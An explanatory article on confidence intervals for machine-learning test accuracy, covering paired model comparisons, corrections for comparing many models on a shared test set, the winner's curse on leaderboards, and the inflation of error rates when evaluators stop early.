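# Confidence intervals on test accuracy when models are compared repeatedly on the same test set

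## What a confidence interval on test accuracy guarantees

Researchers usually measure a machine-learning model on a *test set* of n labelled items (questions with known answers) that the developers hold out from training and use only for scoring. A model that answers 800 of 1,000 items correctly has a test accuracy of 80%. Another 1,000 items of the same kind would have produced a slightly different figure, and a confidence interval quantifies that uncertainty, for example as 80% plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. Many results are reported without one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of over 400 papers on benchmarks (test sets that many groups share), of which only 16% reported any statistics.

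Textbook confidence intervals suit a single model evaluated once. In practice, hundreds of models share a popular test set, engineers watch the scores while an evaluation is still running, and they design the next model after seeing how the last one did. Whether an interval remains valid under these conditions depends on what it guarantees.

### What is random and what is fixed

"Accuracy" can mean two different quantities. The *full-test-set score* is the share of all n items in a particular test set that the model answers correctly, and it is known once the model has been run on every item. The *population accuracy* is the share of correct answers the model would give on new items from the distribution that supplied the test set, and it can't be observed directly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from an unseen "super-population" of questions,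 which allows a finite test set to provide information about items outside it. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". The intervals below are for population accuracy; an interval for the full-test-set score needs a different calculation.

*Coverage* is the probability, over the random draw of the data, that an interval contains the true value. The *error level* α is the permitted probability that it does not, so a 95% interval has α = 0.05. If we repeatedly drew 1,000 fresh items, scored the same model on them and calculated a 95% interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the model's population accuracy. The intervals would vary with the items, but the population accuracy would stay the same.

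The 95% coverage of a confidence interval is a property of the procedure that produces it. A finished interval, say 77.5% to 82.5%, either contains the population accuracy or doesn't. A Bayesian credible interval does contain the true accuracy with a stated probability, such as 95%, but it also requires a prior distribution over possible accuracies. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that people often confuse the two, and *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) gives the Bayesian interpretation when explaining a confidence interval. In repeated comparisons, the procedure includes choosing which model to report and when to stop scoring, so a change in either can invalidate the 95% coverage even if the interval is calculated correctly.

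Language models add a second source of chance, because the same model can answer the same question differently on two runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes this "prediction noise" from the "data noise" that comes from drawing a particular set of questions. With one answer per question, the standard formulas already include both. The spread across reruns on the same questions captures only the prediction noise. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions deterministically, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Reruns would show zero spread, but each model's number of correct answers has a standard deviation of about 5 across different draws of questions, so the two-question lead is very weak evidence that one model is better.

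### Two intervals for one accuracy

Write p̂ for the observed score. The usual interval rests on the central limit theorem: the average of many independent scores follows approximately a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. For right-or-wrong scores the standard error, which is the typical distance between p̂ and the population accuracy, is about √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), and a normal variable falls within 1.96 standard errors of its mean 95% of the time. The interval is therefore

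p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, avoids the approximation. The general form, from MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, concerns a sum S of n independent variables, the i-th of which always lies between aᵢ and bᵢ:

P(|S − E[S]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

Each item contributes 0 or 1 to the number of correct answers, so every range bᵢ − aᵢ equals 1 and the sum in the denominator is n. An error of ε in the average is an error of t = nε in the sum, and the right-hand side becomes 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to α and solving for ε gives the half-width, the distance from the interval's centre to its end:

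ε = √(ln(2/α) / (2n)).

For a model that scores 80%, the two methods give these 95% half-widths, in percentage points:

| Items | Normal approximation | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±2.5 | ±4.3 |
| 10,000 | ±0.8 | ±1.4 |

The normal and Hoeffding intervals both shrink with the square root of the number of test items, so an interval from ten times as many items is about a third as wide. Hoeffding's is wider because its formula doesn't use the score, so it has to cover the worst case, an accuracy of 50%, where results vary most. At a score of 95% on 1,000 items, the normal half-width falls to 1.4 points, while Hoeffding's stays at 4.3.

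Hoeffding's interval has coverage of at least 1 − α for every n and every accuracy. Exact calculation with the binomial distribution (the distribution of the number of heads in n coin flips) gives the same guarantee with a narrower interval. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives the example of a classifier with 38 errors on 100 items at α = 0.1. Hoeffding's formula places the true error rate between 0.26 and 0.50, while the exact calculation places it between 0.30 and 0.47. Hoeffding's formula remains useful mainly because α enters it through a logarithm, so the interval widens slowly as α shrinks. On 1,000 items, reducing α from 0.05 to 0.005 widens the interval only from ±4.3 to ±5.5 points. This matters for repeated comparison because most corrections for it use a smaller α.

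### Where the normal interval fails

If a model answers all 20 items of a test set correctly, then p̂(1 − p̂) = 0, so the standard error is zero and the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals like this, and others that extended above 100%, on a real 20-question benchmark of tool use.

The less visible failure is low coverage. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 population accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 test sets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, the nominal 95% normal interval missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. That figure averages over easy and hard cases. A model with a population accuracy of 95% will make two errors or fewer on a 100-item test set about 12% of the time. The observed score is then too high and, because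 the standard error is calculated from that score, the interval is too short to include 95%. A direct binomial calculation puts coverage for this model near 88%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern, with the worst coverage at small n and high accuracy. This matters in practice because strong models score high and specialised test sets tend to be small.

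Good replacements include the Wilson interval, which contains every accuracy p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p rather than from the score. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The Wilson interval is also approximate. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, its coverage mostly stayed within 0.025 of the target but dropped to 0.89 in an extreme case with 11 items and 95% accuracy. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which inverts the exact binomial calculation, is somewhat wider and almost always has a coverage rate above 95%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval.

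The full title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper mentions "a few hundred" items, but they don't set a minimum for using the normal interval because it depends on the accuracy and on how the items are related. Miller, who recommends the normal interval as the default, had large evaluations in mind, where the choice of interval makes little difference. For 800 correct out of 1,000, the normal interval is 77.5% to 82.5% and Wilson's is 77.4% to 82.4%.

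### Comparing two models on the same items

Most people use test scores to judge whether one model is better than another. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 78% on the same 1,000 items. Their separate intervals, 77.5% to 82.5% and 75.4% to 80.6%, overlap heavily. Combining the two standard errors as if the models had been tested on different items gives a difference of 2.0 ± 3.6 points, so B could well be the better model.

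That calculation throws away the information about which items each model got right. Suppose the item-by-item results are:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 760 | 40 |
| A wrong | 20 | 180 |

The *paired difference* on an item is A's score minus B's. It is +1 on 40 items, −1 on 20 and 0 on the other 940. Its average is 0.02, as before, but its variance is 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596, so the standard error is √(0.0596/1,000), or 0.77 points. With the same data, the interval for the difference is now 2.0 ± 1.5 points, which excludes zero. The 940 items on which the models agree give no evidence about which is better, and pairing stops their difficulty from adding noise. Using the unpaired formula amounts to assuming that A and B make unrelated mistakes, in which case they would disagree on about 332 items instead of 60.

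Real models tend to make mistakes on the same items. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Because they disagreed on only 15% of images, rather than the 38% that the unpaired formula assumes, a paired interval for the difference in their accuracy is a bit over a third narrower.

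The example above, with disagreement on 6% of items, is a favourable one: two versions of one model might look like that, two unrelated models less so. Across many benchmarks, Wang finds that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. On 1,000 items at 80% accuracy that means about ±2.5 points, and a two-point lead would remain unsettled. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models near 50% must differ by 11 points to pass the usual 5% threshold without pairing and by 8 points with it. Averaging many answers per question brings the requirement down to between 2 and 4 points, because prediction noise then largely disappears. (Those repeated answers do not count as extra items. The analyst averages them within each question first.)

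Miller recommends the paired analysis wherever it is practicable and calls the gain "free". The analysis needs item-level results, so a reader with only two published scores must use the wider, unpaired interval. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of paired comparisons, every non-Bayesian method they tried produced intervals that contained the true difference too rarely when n was small. Pairing also does not directly narrow an interval based on Hoeffding's inequality. The difference on each item can range from −1 to +1, so the half-width is double that for one model's accuracy, or 8.6 points on 1,000 items, however often the models agree.

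### What has to hold for one interval

Behind the 95% stand three conditions, whichever of these formulas produced the interval.

1. The model was fixed before anyone saw the test data.
2. The items are independent draws from the population of interest.
3. The number of items was fixed in advance.

Langford describes the condition on the model as a protocol between a learner and a verifier, in which the learner must commit to a classifier without knowing the test examples. A program that violates this condition by storing the test items and their answers scores 100% on them, so its interval on 1,000 items will be at or near 100% however it performs on new items. The formula assumes that each item is a fresh trial for the model, but this program has already stored every answer. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues state the general rule that confidence intervals and p-values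 apply "only if the analysis procedure was chosen without examining the data".

Independence fails when items come in groups. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. DROP, a reading benchmark, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. On real model results, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points if the questions are treated as independent and 1.34 if the grouping is taken into account, which widens the interval from ±0.9 to ±2.6 points. One remedy adds the products of deviations for every pair of items within a group to the variance. Another fits a statistical model with one shared correlation for all such pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests running both, since a disagreement between them can reveal that some passages have far more redundant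 questions than others.

The condition that the sample size be fixed in advance is the easiest to break without noticing. If an evaluator plans to score 1,000 items but stops at item 430 because the difference has just become convincing, n depends on the results, and the formula for a fixed n no longer applies.

### Three ways of looking more than once

Scoring many models that were all fixed in advance breaks none of these conditions for any one of them. If a laboratory freezes twenty models and then runs them all on the same 1,000 items, each interval still has 95% coverage. The laboratory cannot claim at the 95% level that all twenty intervals are right at once, which is a stronger property called *simultaneous coverage*. It also cannot pick out the top scorer and claim 95% coverage for that model's interval. Which model scores highest depends on the items, and a model can come first because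 the items drawn happened to favor it, so the reported interval no longer meets the condition that the model be fixed before the data.

A different problem can arise, even with only two frozen models, when an evaluator watches the results as items accumulate and lets them determine the sample size. A *look* is an inspection of the results that could lead to a decision. An evaluator who takes many looks and stops at the first interval that excludes zero will tend to stop when chance has pushed the difference away from zero. Someone who glances at the running score every minute but always continues to the planned 1,000 items, and reports only the final interval, loses no coverage because the glances don't affect the sample size. Arviv and colleagues accordingly define "peeking" as checking the results during data collection and acting on them.

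With *adaptive choice*, developers choose the next model using scores already obtained on the same test set. Every model after the first then violates the condition that the model was fixed before the data, even if each one is run on all n items and every score is published. This happens even if no developer has read a test question, because the scores carry information about the items, and a change that someone keeps because it raised the score may have raised it only on those items. The number of models tested does not determine how large the correction should be, because, as Dwork and colleagues point out, the analyst would have tried other procedures had the data come out differently, and the number of these untried alternatives can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

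In one afternoon, a project can easily check interim results, compare many models, and design new ones based on earlier scores. Arviv and colleagues describe training pipelines that produce hundreds or thousands of candidate models, where early stopping removes the faulty ones and saves most of the computation. Their method corrects for checking interim results. They acknowledge that comparing many models requires a further correction, which they omit for simplicity. Neither correction would cover a candidate designed after reading the previous batch's scores.

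## Many models fixed in advance: coverage for one and coverage for all

The laboratory in the earlier example scores twenty frozen models on the same 1,000 items and computes a 95% interval for each. If the intervals missed the true accuracies independently, all twenty would contain them with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so at least one would miss 64% of the time. With 100 models, at least one would miss 99.4% of the time.

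Models that answer the same items don't err independently, so the chance that at least one interval misses can differ from 64%. If all twenty models were identical, their intervals would all miss together on 5% of test sets. If the misses never coincided, exactly one interval would miss on every test set, because 20 × 5% = 100%. The average number of misses per test set is one in both cases, as it is under independence.

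### The highest score is too high on average

Suppose all twenty models have a population accuracy of exactly 80%. On 1,000 items the standard error is 1.26 points. Each model's score averages 80% over repeated test sets, but the highest of the twenty scores averages more. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average excess as σ × m_N, where σ is the size of the noise (here the standard error) and m_N is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For twenty draws m_N is 1.87, so the top score averages about 82.4%, although none of the models would average more than 80% on new items. The top score averages 83.2% for 100 such models and about 84% for 1,000.

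The usual 95% Wilson interval around the top score covers the winner's true accuracy only about 60% of the time. The interval lies wholly above the true accuracy of 80% whenever at least one of the twenty scores is more than 1.96 standard errors too high, which happens with probability 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

The bias does not depend on scores being normally distributed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) includes a short proof for any noisy scores that are independent and identically distributed. The highest of N scores is below some value x only if all N are. If each score is below x with probability F, the highest is below x with probability F^N, which is smaller than F. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize's value.

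Real differences between the models reduce the bias, because the winner is then selected partly for its true accuracy. *Decision System Engineering* multiplies the bias by √(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality. If the twenty population accuracies were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, λ would be 0.94 and the bias would fall from 2.4 points to 0.6. Overlapping errors also reduce the bias, because an easy sample of items that raises every model's score equally doesn't affect which one wins. For equally good models whose scores have correlation ρ, the bias shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.6, roughly what the agreement among the ImageNet classifiers implies, it falls from 2.4 points to 1.5.

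Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the bias on real leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, two of 173 models shared first place in February 2026 with 79.2%, and the estimated bias was 0.9 points. If all 173 models were equally good and independent, the formula above would give about 4.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a set of only 50 tasks.

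Xu and colleagues use a bootstrap, which imitates drawing new test sets by resampling items from the existing one. They draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with replacement, rank the models on them, and measure how far the winner's score on the draw exceeds the same model's score on all 500 tasks. They use smaller draws because full-size ones would treat chance gaps between equally good models as real. The correction is the average excess over 5,000 draws, scaled down because smaller draws are noisier. To check it, they ranked the models on a random half of each benchmark and re-scored the winner on the other half. The average error fell from 2.38 points before the correction to 0.73 after it, so the correction removes most of the bias but not all of it. They warn that it can overshoot when the true gaps are about as large as the noise. The correction also moves only the centre of the winner's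 interval and does not determine how wide the interval should be.

### The union bound

Write Aᵢ for the event that the i-th interval misses. Whatever the relation between these events,

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₖ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₖ).

Across all the test sets that could have been drawn, the left side counts a test set once if at least one interval misses on it. The right side counts it once for every interval that misses, so a test set on which three intervals miss is counted three times. The right side can therefore be larger than the left but never smaller.

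The Bonferroni correction gives each of k intervals an error level of α/k. These levels sum to α, so all k intervals are right at once with probability at least 1 − α. For twenty models and a joint guarantee of 95%, each interval gets an error level of 0.0025. The levels need not be equal. A laboratory could assign 0.03 to its main model and divide the remaining 0.02 among the others, provided it fixes the division before seeing the scores.

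Putting α/k in place of α in Hoeffding's half-width gives the half-width for k models:

ε = √(ln(2k/α) / (2n)).

For n = 10,000 and α = 0.05, in percentage points:

| Models (k) | Hoeffding | Normal approximation at a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.4 | ±0.8 |
| 100 | ±2.0 | ±1.4 |
| 10,000 | ±2.5 | ±1.8 |

Covering ten thousand models less than doubles the width of Hoeffding's interval, because the width depends on k only through the square root of a logarithm. Keeping the half-width at 1.4 points for all 10,000 would require a test set 3.5 times as large. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the same result as an error of order √(log k / n) for k fixed predictors. The half-widths in the normal column grow a little faster in proportion, and the normal approximation is least accurate this far into the tails, so an exact binomial interval at level α/k is safer.

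In the formula, k is the number of models that could have ended up in the report. A lab that scores 100 models and publishes the best five has k = 100, unless it named those five before scoring them.

Simultaneous coverage also makes the interval for the winner valid. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (Rink and Brannath, 2022) points out that the selected model's interval can be wrong only if at least one of the k intervals is wrong, so its error probability is at most α however the selection was made. For twenty models on 1,000 items, Hoeffding's half-width rises from 4.3 to 5.8 points, so a winner that scores 82.4% has an interval from 76.6% to 88.2%. The centre of this interval is still biased upward, but the interval is wide enough to allow for that.

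Bonferroni's correction does not assume independent errors, because the counting argument holds however often two intervals miss together. People often say that it does, probably because of the formula 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ, which gave the 64% above and does assume independence. Šidák's correction uses that formula and gives each of twenty intervals an error level of 0.00256 instead of 0.0025. The gain is negligible, and its coverage guarantee can fail when one interval's miss makes another's less likely.

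Dependence between the intervals only affects how much of the permitted error goes unused. With twenty independent intervals at level 0.0025, the probability that at least one misses is 4.9%, so the union bound of 5% is nearly exact. That probability falls to 0.25% if the twenty models are copies of one model, and the intervals are then far wider than necessary. The union bound still requires each interval to be valid on its own at level α/k, which is no longer true once earlier scores have influenced the choice of model.

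### How many models can share ImageNet

The half-width barely changes with k, so a small improvement in the calculation greatly increases the number of models that a given half-width permits. In 2019, Mania and colleagues worked out how many models, all fixed in advance, could share ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a 95% probability that every score is within one percentage point of its population accuracy.

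Hoeffding's inequality bounds each model's miss probability at 2 exp(−2 × 50,000 × 0.01²) = 2e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00009. Dividing 0.05 by that, as the union bound allows, gives 550 models. Mania and colleagues also used a union bound but got 257,397 models. They assumed that every model has a population accuracy of 75.6%, the average of their 66 classifiers, and calculated the binomial probability of a one-point error exactly.

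The whole gap, a factor of nearly 470, comes from the miss probability for a single model. Hoeffding's formula allows for the largest possible variance, 0.25 per item, while a model at 75.6% accuracy has a variance of 0.184. Using the smaller variance changes the exponent from −10 to about −13.6 and makes a miss 35 times less likely. The remaining factor of about 13 comes from using a simple exponential, which overstates the tail of a bell-shaped distribution, and one point is 5.2 standard errors out in that tail. The difference in interval width is modest. For 257,397 models, Hoeffding's half-width is 1.27 points instead of 1. The larger count also depends on the assumed accuracy. For models near 50%, the exact calculation allows only somewhat more than 6,000.

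The calculations so far ignore the overlap between models. Pairs of the 66 classifiers agreed on 85% of the images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes were independent. If one classifier's score is not much too high, a second that agrees with it on 85% of the images is unlikely to score far too high, because only the other 15% can separate their scores. Mania and colleagues used this to refine the union bound. Their bound counts the full miss probability only for one reference model, using a threshold slightly below one point. For every other model, it adds only the probability that the model's score is a full point off while the reference model's score is off by less than the threshold.

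The refinement let about four times as many models share the test set, or roughly a million, but for a fixed number of models it narrows the interval by only about 5%. The count reaches about 100 million under a stronger assumption, that some images are so easy that every model gets them right and that the models err independently on the rest. This assumption is only partly realistic. All 66 classifiers were right on 27.8% of the images, but all 66 were also wrong on 4.7%, which would practically never happen if they made independent mistakes on the hard images. Mania and colleagues argue that this extra overlap probably makes the number of models that can share the test set even larger.

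On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, twenty networks picked at random from an automated architecture search agreed on 97.5% of the images on average. The pairwise refinement allowed about ten times as many models as the plain bound. Such searches typically produce near-identical candidates, so the plain correction is most conservative where k is largest.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models answered incorrectly on 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in the MMLU-Pro knowledge test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. When they failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports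 a corresponding figure near 60% for 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of language-model benchmarks. The 87% and 60% figures suggest that the models share causes of error, but they can't be used directly in the refined bound, which depends on how often models are both right or both wrong.

### Holm's procedure

Bonferroni's correction treats every comparison as if all the others might be false alarms. In 1979, Sture Holm published a procedure that relaxes this correction with each difference it finds. The procedure uses the p-value of each comparison, which is the probability that two equally accurate models would show a difference at least as large as the one observed.

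Suppose a laboratory compares five new models with its current one, and the p-values, in order, are those in the first column. The other columns give the threshold that each p-value has to meet at α = 0.05. (The last one belongs to a method described further below.)

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
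| 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Holm's procedure compares the smallest of m p-values with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here that is the fourth, so the laboratory can declare three differences real, compared with one under Bonferroni's correction.

The proof uses the union bound again. Suppose m₀ of the m differences are not real. When the procedure reaches the first of these, it has passed at most m − m₀ real ones, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. A false declaration therefore requires at least one of the m₀ unreal differences to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less, which happens with probability at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α. This proof doesn't assume independence either. Holm's procedure declares every difference that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more, so there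 is little reason to prefer Bonferroni for yes-or-no decisions.

*Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons* (2021) notes that single-step corrections such as Bonferroni's, unlike stepwise ones, come with matching simultaneous confidence intervals. Holm's correction is stepwise, so it lacks these intervals for someone who needs to know how large each difference is, and not only whether it exists.

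Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's procedure to published scores of nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between the top two. All three gaps exceed two standard errors, so each would have been significant at the 5% level without correction. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired comparison because only total scores were public. Item-level results might well have settled some of these cases.

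Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairs, although only the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking were of interest, because the scores determine which pairs are neighbours. *MoE–LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) also corrects for all 28 pairs among its eight systems, and explains that the number of comparisons then doesn't depend on which systems score highest. An analyst who first finds the two best systems and then corrects for only one comparison has corrected for too few.

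When candidates have a natural order, one can sometimes test them all without correcting for multiplicity. Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, considers a system that answers a query itself only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, which must be chosen from K options to keep the error rate below a limit. Raising the threshold can only reduce the errors, so one can test the thresholds from strictest to loosest, each at the full α, and stop at the first failure. Approving any unsafe threshold then requires wrongly approving the first unsafe one in the order, and that single test has error probability α. With 100 thresholds and α = 0.1, the margin added to the observed error rate is 1.73 times smaller than with Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound. The order must be fixed before the test. Unrelated models rarely have such an order, but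 successively more compressed versions of one model might.

### Resampling the largest deviation

The refined bound of Mania and colleagues needs a figure for how far the models agree. Resampling reads the overlap directly from the item-level results. In its basic form:

1. Draw n items with replacement from the test set, keeping the results of all k models on each item together.
2. For each model, calculate how far its score on the draw lies from its score on the full test set, in standard errors.
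3. Record the largest of these k deviations.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the value c that 95% of the recorded maxima do not exceed.

The simultaneous interval for each model is its score ± c standard errors. If the models are copies of one another, the largest deviation is the same as any other, and c is about 1.96. For twenty independent models, c is about 3.02, almost the same as the Bonferroni value. Real models fall between these cases, and the analyst doesn't have to specify how correlated their scores are.

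Rink and Brannath use a more elaborate version that yields lower bounds, which suit claims that a model's accuracy is at least some value. They tried it on a breast-cancer data set with 175 test cases. With six finalists, the lower bound for the selected model's accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 91.0% for Clopper-Pearson intervals with Šidák's correction. If they had evaluated only one model on the test set, its Clopper-Pearson bound would have been 92.6%. With their method, allowing six finalists therefore made little difference to the lower bound in this example, presumably because the six models were so similar. Their test accuracies all rounded to 96.0%.

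The guarantee is approximate, since the draws only imitate new test sets. In 5,000 simulated runs per setting, with test sets of 50 to 150 items, Rink and Brannath found that their bounds reached the target coverage more reliably than the alternatives and were often somewhat conservative. The method fails for a model with a perfect score, because redrawing items that are all correct produces no variation. Rink and Brannath suggest an exact binomial bound for that case. When k is very large, c depends on rare draws far out in the tail, where resampling is less reliable than Hoeffding's inequality or an exact calculation.

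### Comparing every pair

A ranking of k models implies k(k − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons: 190 for twenty models and 4,950 for a hundred. The number grows with the square of k, but the logarithm of k² is only twice the logarithm of k, so the intervals widen much less than the count suggests. Take 100 models on 10,000 items, and suppose that any two disagree on 15% of them and have similar scores. The standard error of a paired difference is then about 0.39 points, and the half-widths from the normal approximation are:

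| Comparisons | Number | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, named in advance | 1 | ±0.8 |
| Every model against one baseline | 99 | ±1.3 |
| Every pair | 4,950 | ±1.7 |

With Hoeffding's inequality, correcting for the 100 individual accuracies gives tighter bounds on the differences between models than correcting for all 4,950 pairs. Simultaneous intervals of ±2.0 points for the accuracies imply that every observed difference is within 4.1 points of the true difference, whereas a union bound over the pairs gives ±4.9 points.

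False differences between pairs of models tend to occur together, even if the models have nothing in common, because the comparisons share models. If model A is lucky, it looks better than B, C and D at once. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* simulated four equally good models on 400 questions. Uncorrected tests of the six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of 2,000 repetitions, compared with the 26% expected from six independent tests. Bonferroni's correction reduced the rate to 4%. In real results from six small language models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 did after it, using either Bonferroni's or Holm's method. One of those three narrowly missed the threshold under another defensible statistical model, so a borderline result can remain uncertain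 even after correction.

Tukey's test is designed for comparing all pairs of models. It finds how large the gap between the highest and lowest scores of k equally good models tends to be by chance, and applies that one limit to every pair. It is exact only if every model answers every item and the errors are independent with equal variance. For questions grouped by passage or subject, the same paper recommends Holm or Bonferroni when an exact guarantee is needed.

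Often the aim is only to find the best model, not to rank them all. One can then report a set of models that contains the best one with 95% probability. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) constructs such sets for two student competitions, with test sets of 183 and 1,236 items. A set may leave out the model in fifth place but include the one in sixth, because whether a model can be ruled out depends on how closely its errors track those of the best model as well as on its score. Xu and colleagues group models by the range of ranks each one takes when they redraw the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading group contains 13 of the 173 models if the ranges hold 80% of the redrawn ranks, and 24 if they hold 95%.

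### When some false findings are acceptable

All the corrections so far limit the probability of making even one error. This is appropriate when a single error would be harmful, as with a claim to have the best model or a decision to replace a system in use, but it is too strict for screening. If a team tests 1,000 fine-tuned variants to choose which ones to test again on fresh data, a few false positives do little harm, while a threshold of 0.05/1,000 would discard many real improvements.

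For such cases, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed in 1995 to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among all findings. Their procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position i where the p-value is at most iα/m. The differences with the i smallest p-values then count as real. In the example with five models, four differences pass, compared with three under Holm and one under Bonferroni. If screening at the 5% level yields 40 variants, on average about two of them may not be improvements.

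The choice of correction can change which results a paper reports as significant. *ProactBench* (2026) tested whether one of its scores was correlated with six existing benchmarks, using 16 models and correcting over 36 such tests in all. Three of the six correlations remained significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and none did under Holm. Given this and the small number of models, the correlations are leads to follow up.

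The weaker guarantee has conditions that Holm's lacks. The standard proof requires tests that are independent or positively dependent, and comparisons of all pairs don't automatically qualify, because if B scores high by chance, it looks better against C but A looks worse against B. The 5% also applies to the list as a whole, so someone who takes a single entry from it, particularly one near the threshold, can't claim a 5% error probability for that entry.

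The corresponding method for intervals applies when an analyst selects R of k models by their scores and reports intervals only for those. Giving each interval an error level of αR/k keeps the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true accuracy at or below α, under similar conditions on dependence. With α = 0.05 and 100 models, the error level is 0.005 for each interval if ten are reported. If only the top-scoring model is reported, the level is 0.0005, the same as under Bonferroni's correction.

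## Intervals that shrink as test items accumulate

Bonferroni's and Holm's corrections assume that the evaluator scores all n items before calculating any interval. In practice the scores arrive gradually, and stopping early saves money. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) consider an evaluator who checks the uncertainty after every item and stops once the estimate is accurate enough. They warn that an interval designed for a fixed number of items may then contain the true accuracy less often than its stated confidence level.

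### How stopping picks out the wrong intervals

Suppose two models are equally accurate, and 1,000 laboratories each compare them on their own sample of items. Every laboratory calculates the ordinary 95% interval for the paired difference after 500 items and again after 1,000. About 50 laboratories get an interval that wrongly excludes zero at 500 items, and about 50 get one at 1,000. Only about 17 get one both times, so about 83 get at least one wrong interval. If every laboratory stops at the first interval that excludes zero, about 8.3% of them report a difference that does not exist. Of the 50 that stop at 500 items, about 33 would have had a correct interval at 1,000.

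Suppose an evaluator runs an exact test at the 5% level after every item on which two models disagree, and stops at the first significant result. Only these items help show which model is better, and if the models are equally accurate, each disagreement favours either one with probability ½. The test can't reach significance with five disagreements, because even a 5–0 split has a probability of 6.25%, counting both directions. A 6–0 split is significant, with a probability of 3.1%. The next new chance of a false finding comes at the ninth disagreement, where a split of 8–1 or wider has a probability of 3.9%. The evaluator would already have stopped on the 8–1 splits that began as 6–0, but the others add 2.3 percentage points. By the tenth disagreement, the probability of a false finding is therefore 5.5%, although no single test had an error rate above 3.9%.

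In 1969 Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe published calculations of this kind for longer series. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces some of their results. For coin-flip data with a test after every flip, the error rate reaches 10.7% after 20 flips, 17.1% after 50 and 22.7% after 100. If two models disagree on 6% of items, 100 disagreements take about 1,700 items, a typical benchmark size.

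The overall error rate grows faster when each look follows a batch of items large enough for the normal approximation, because each look can then have the full 5% error rate. McPherson (1974) reported in *Statistics*, a note in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%. The last column below gives the figures for normally distributed data from Ludbrook's table. The other two columns give the sum of the error levels and the error rate calculated as if the looks were independent.

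| Looks at the 5% level | Sum of error levels | If looks were independent | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 100% | 64% | 24.8% |
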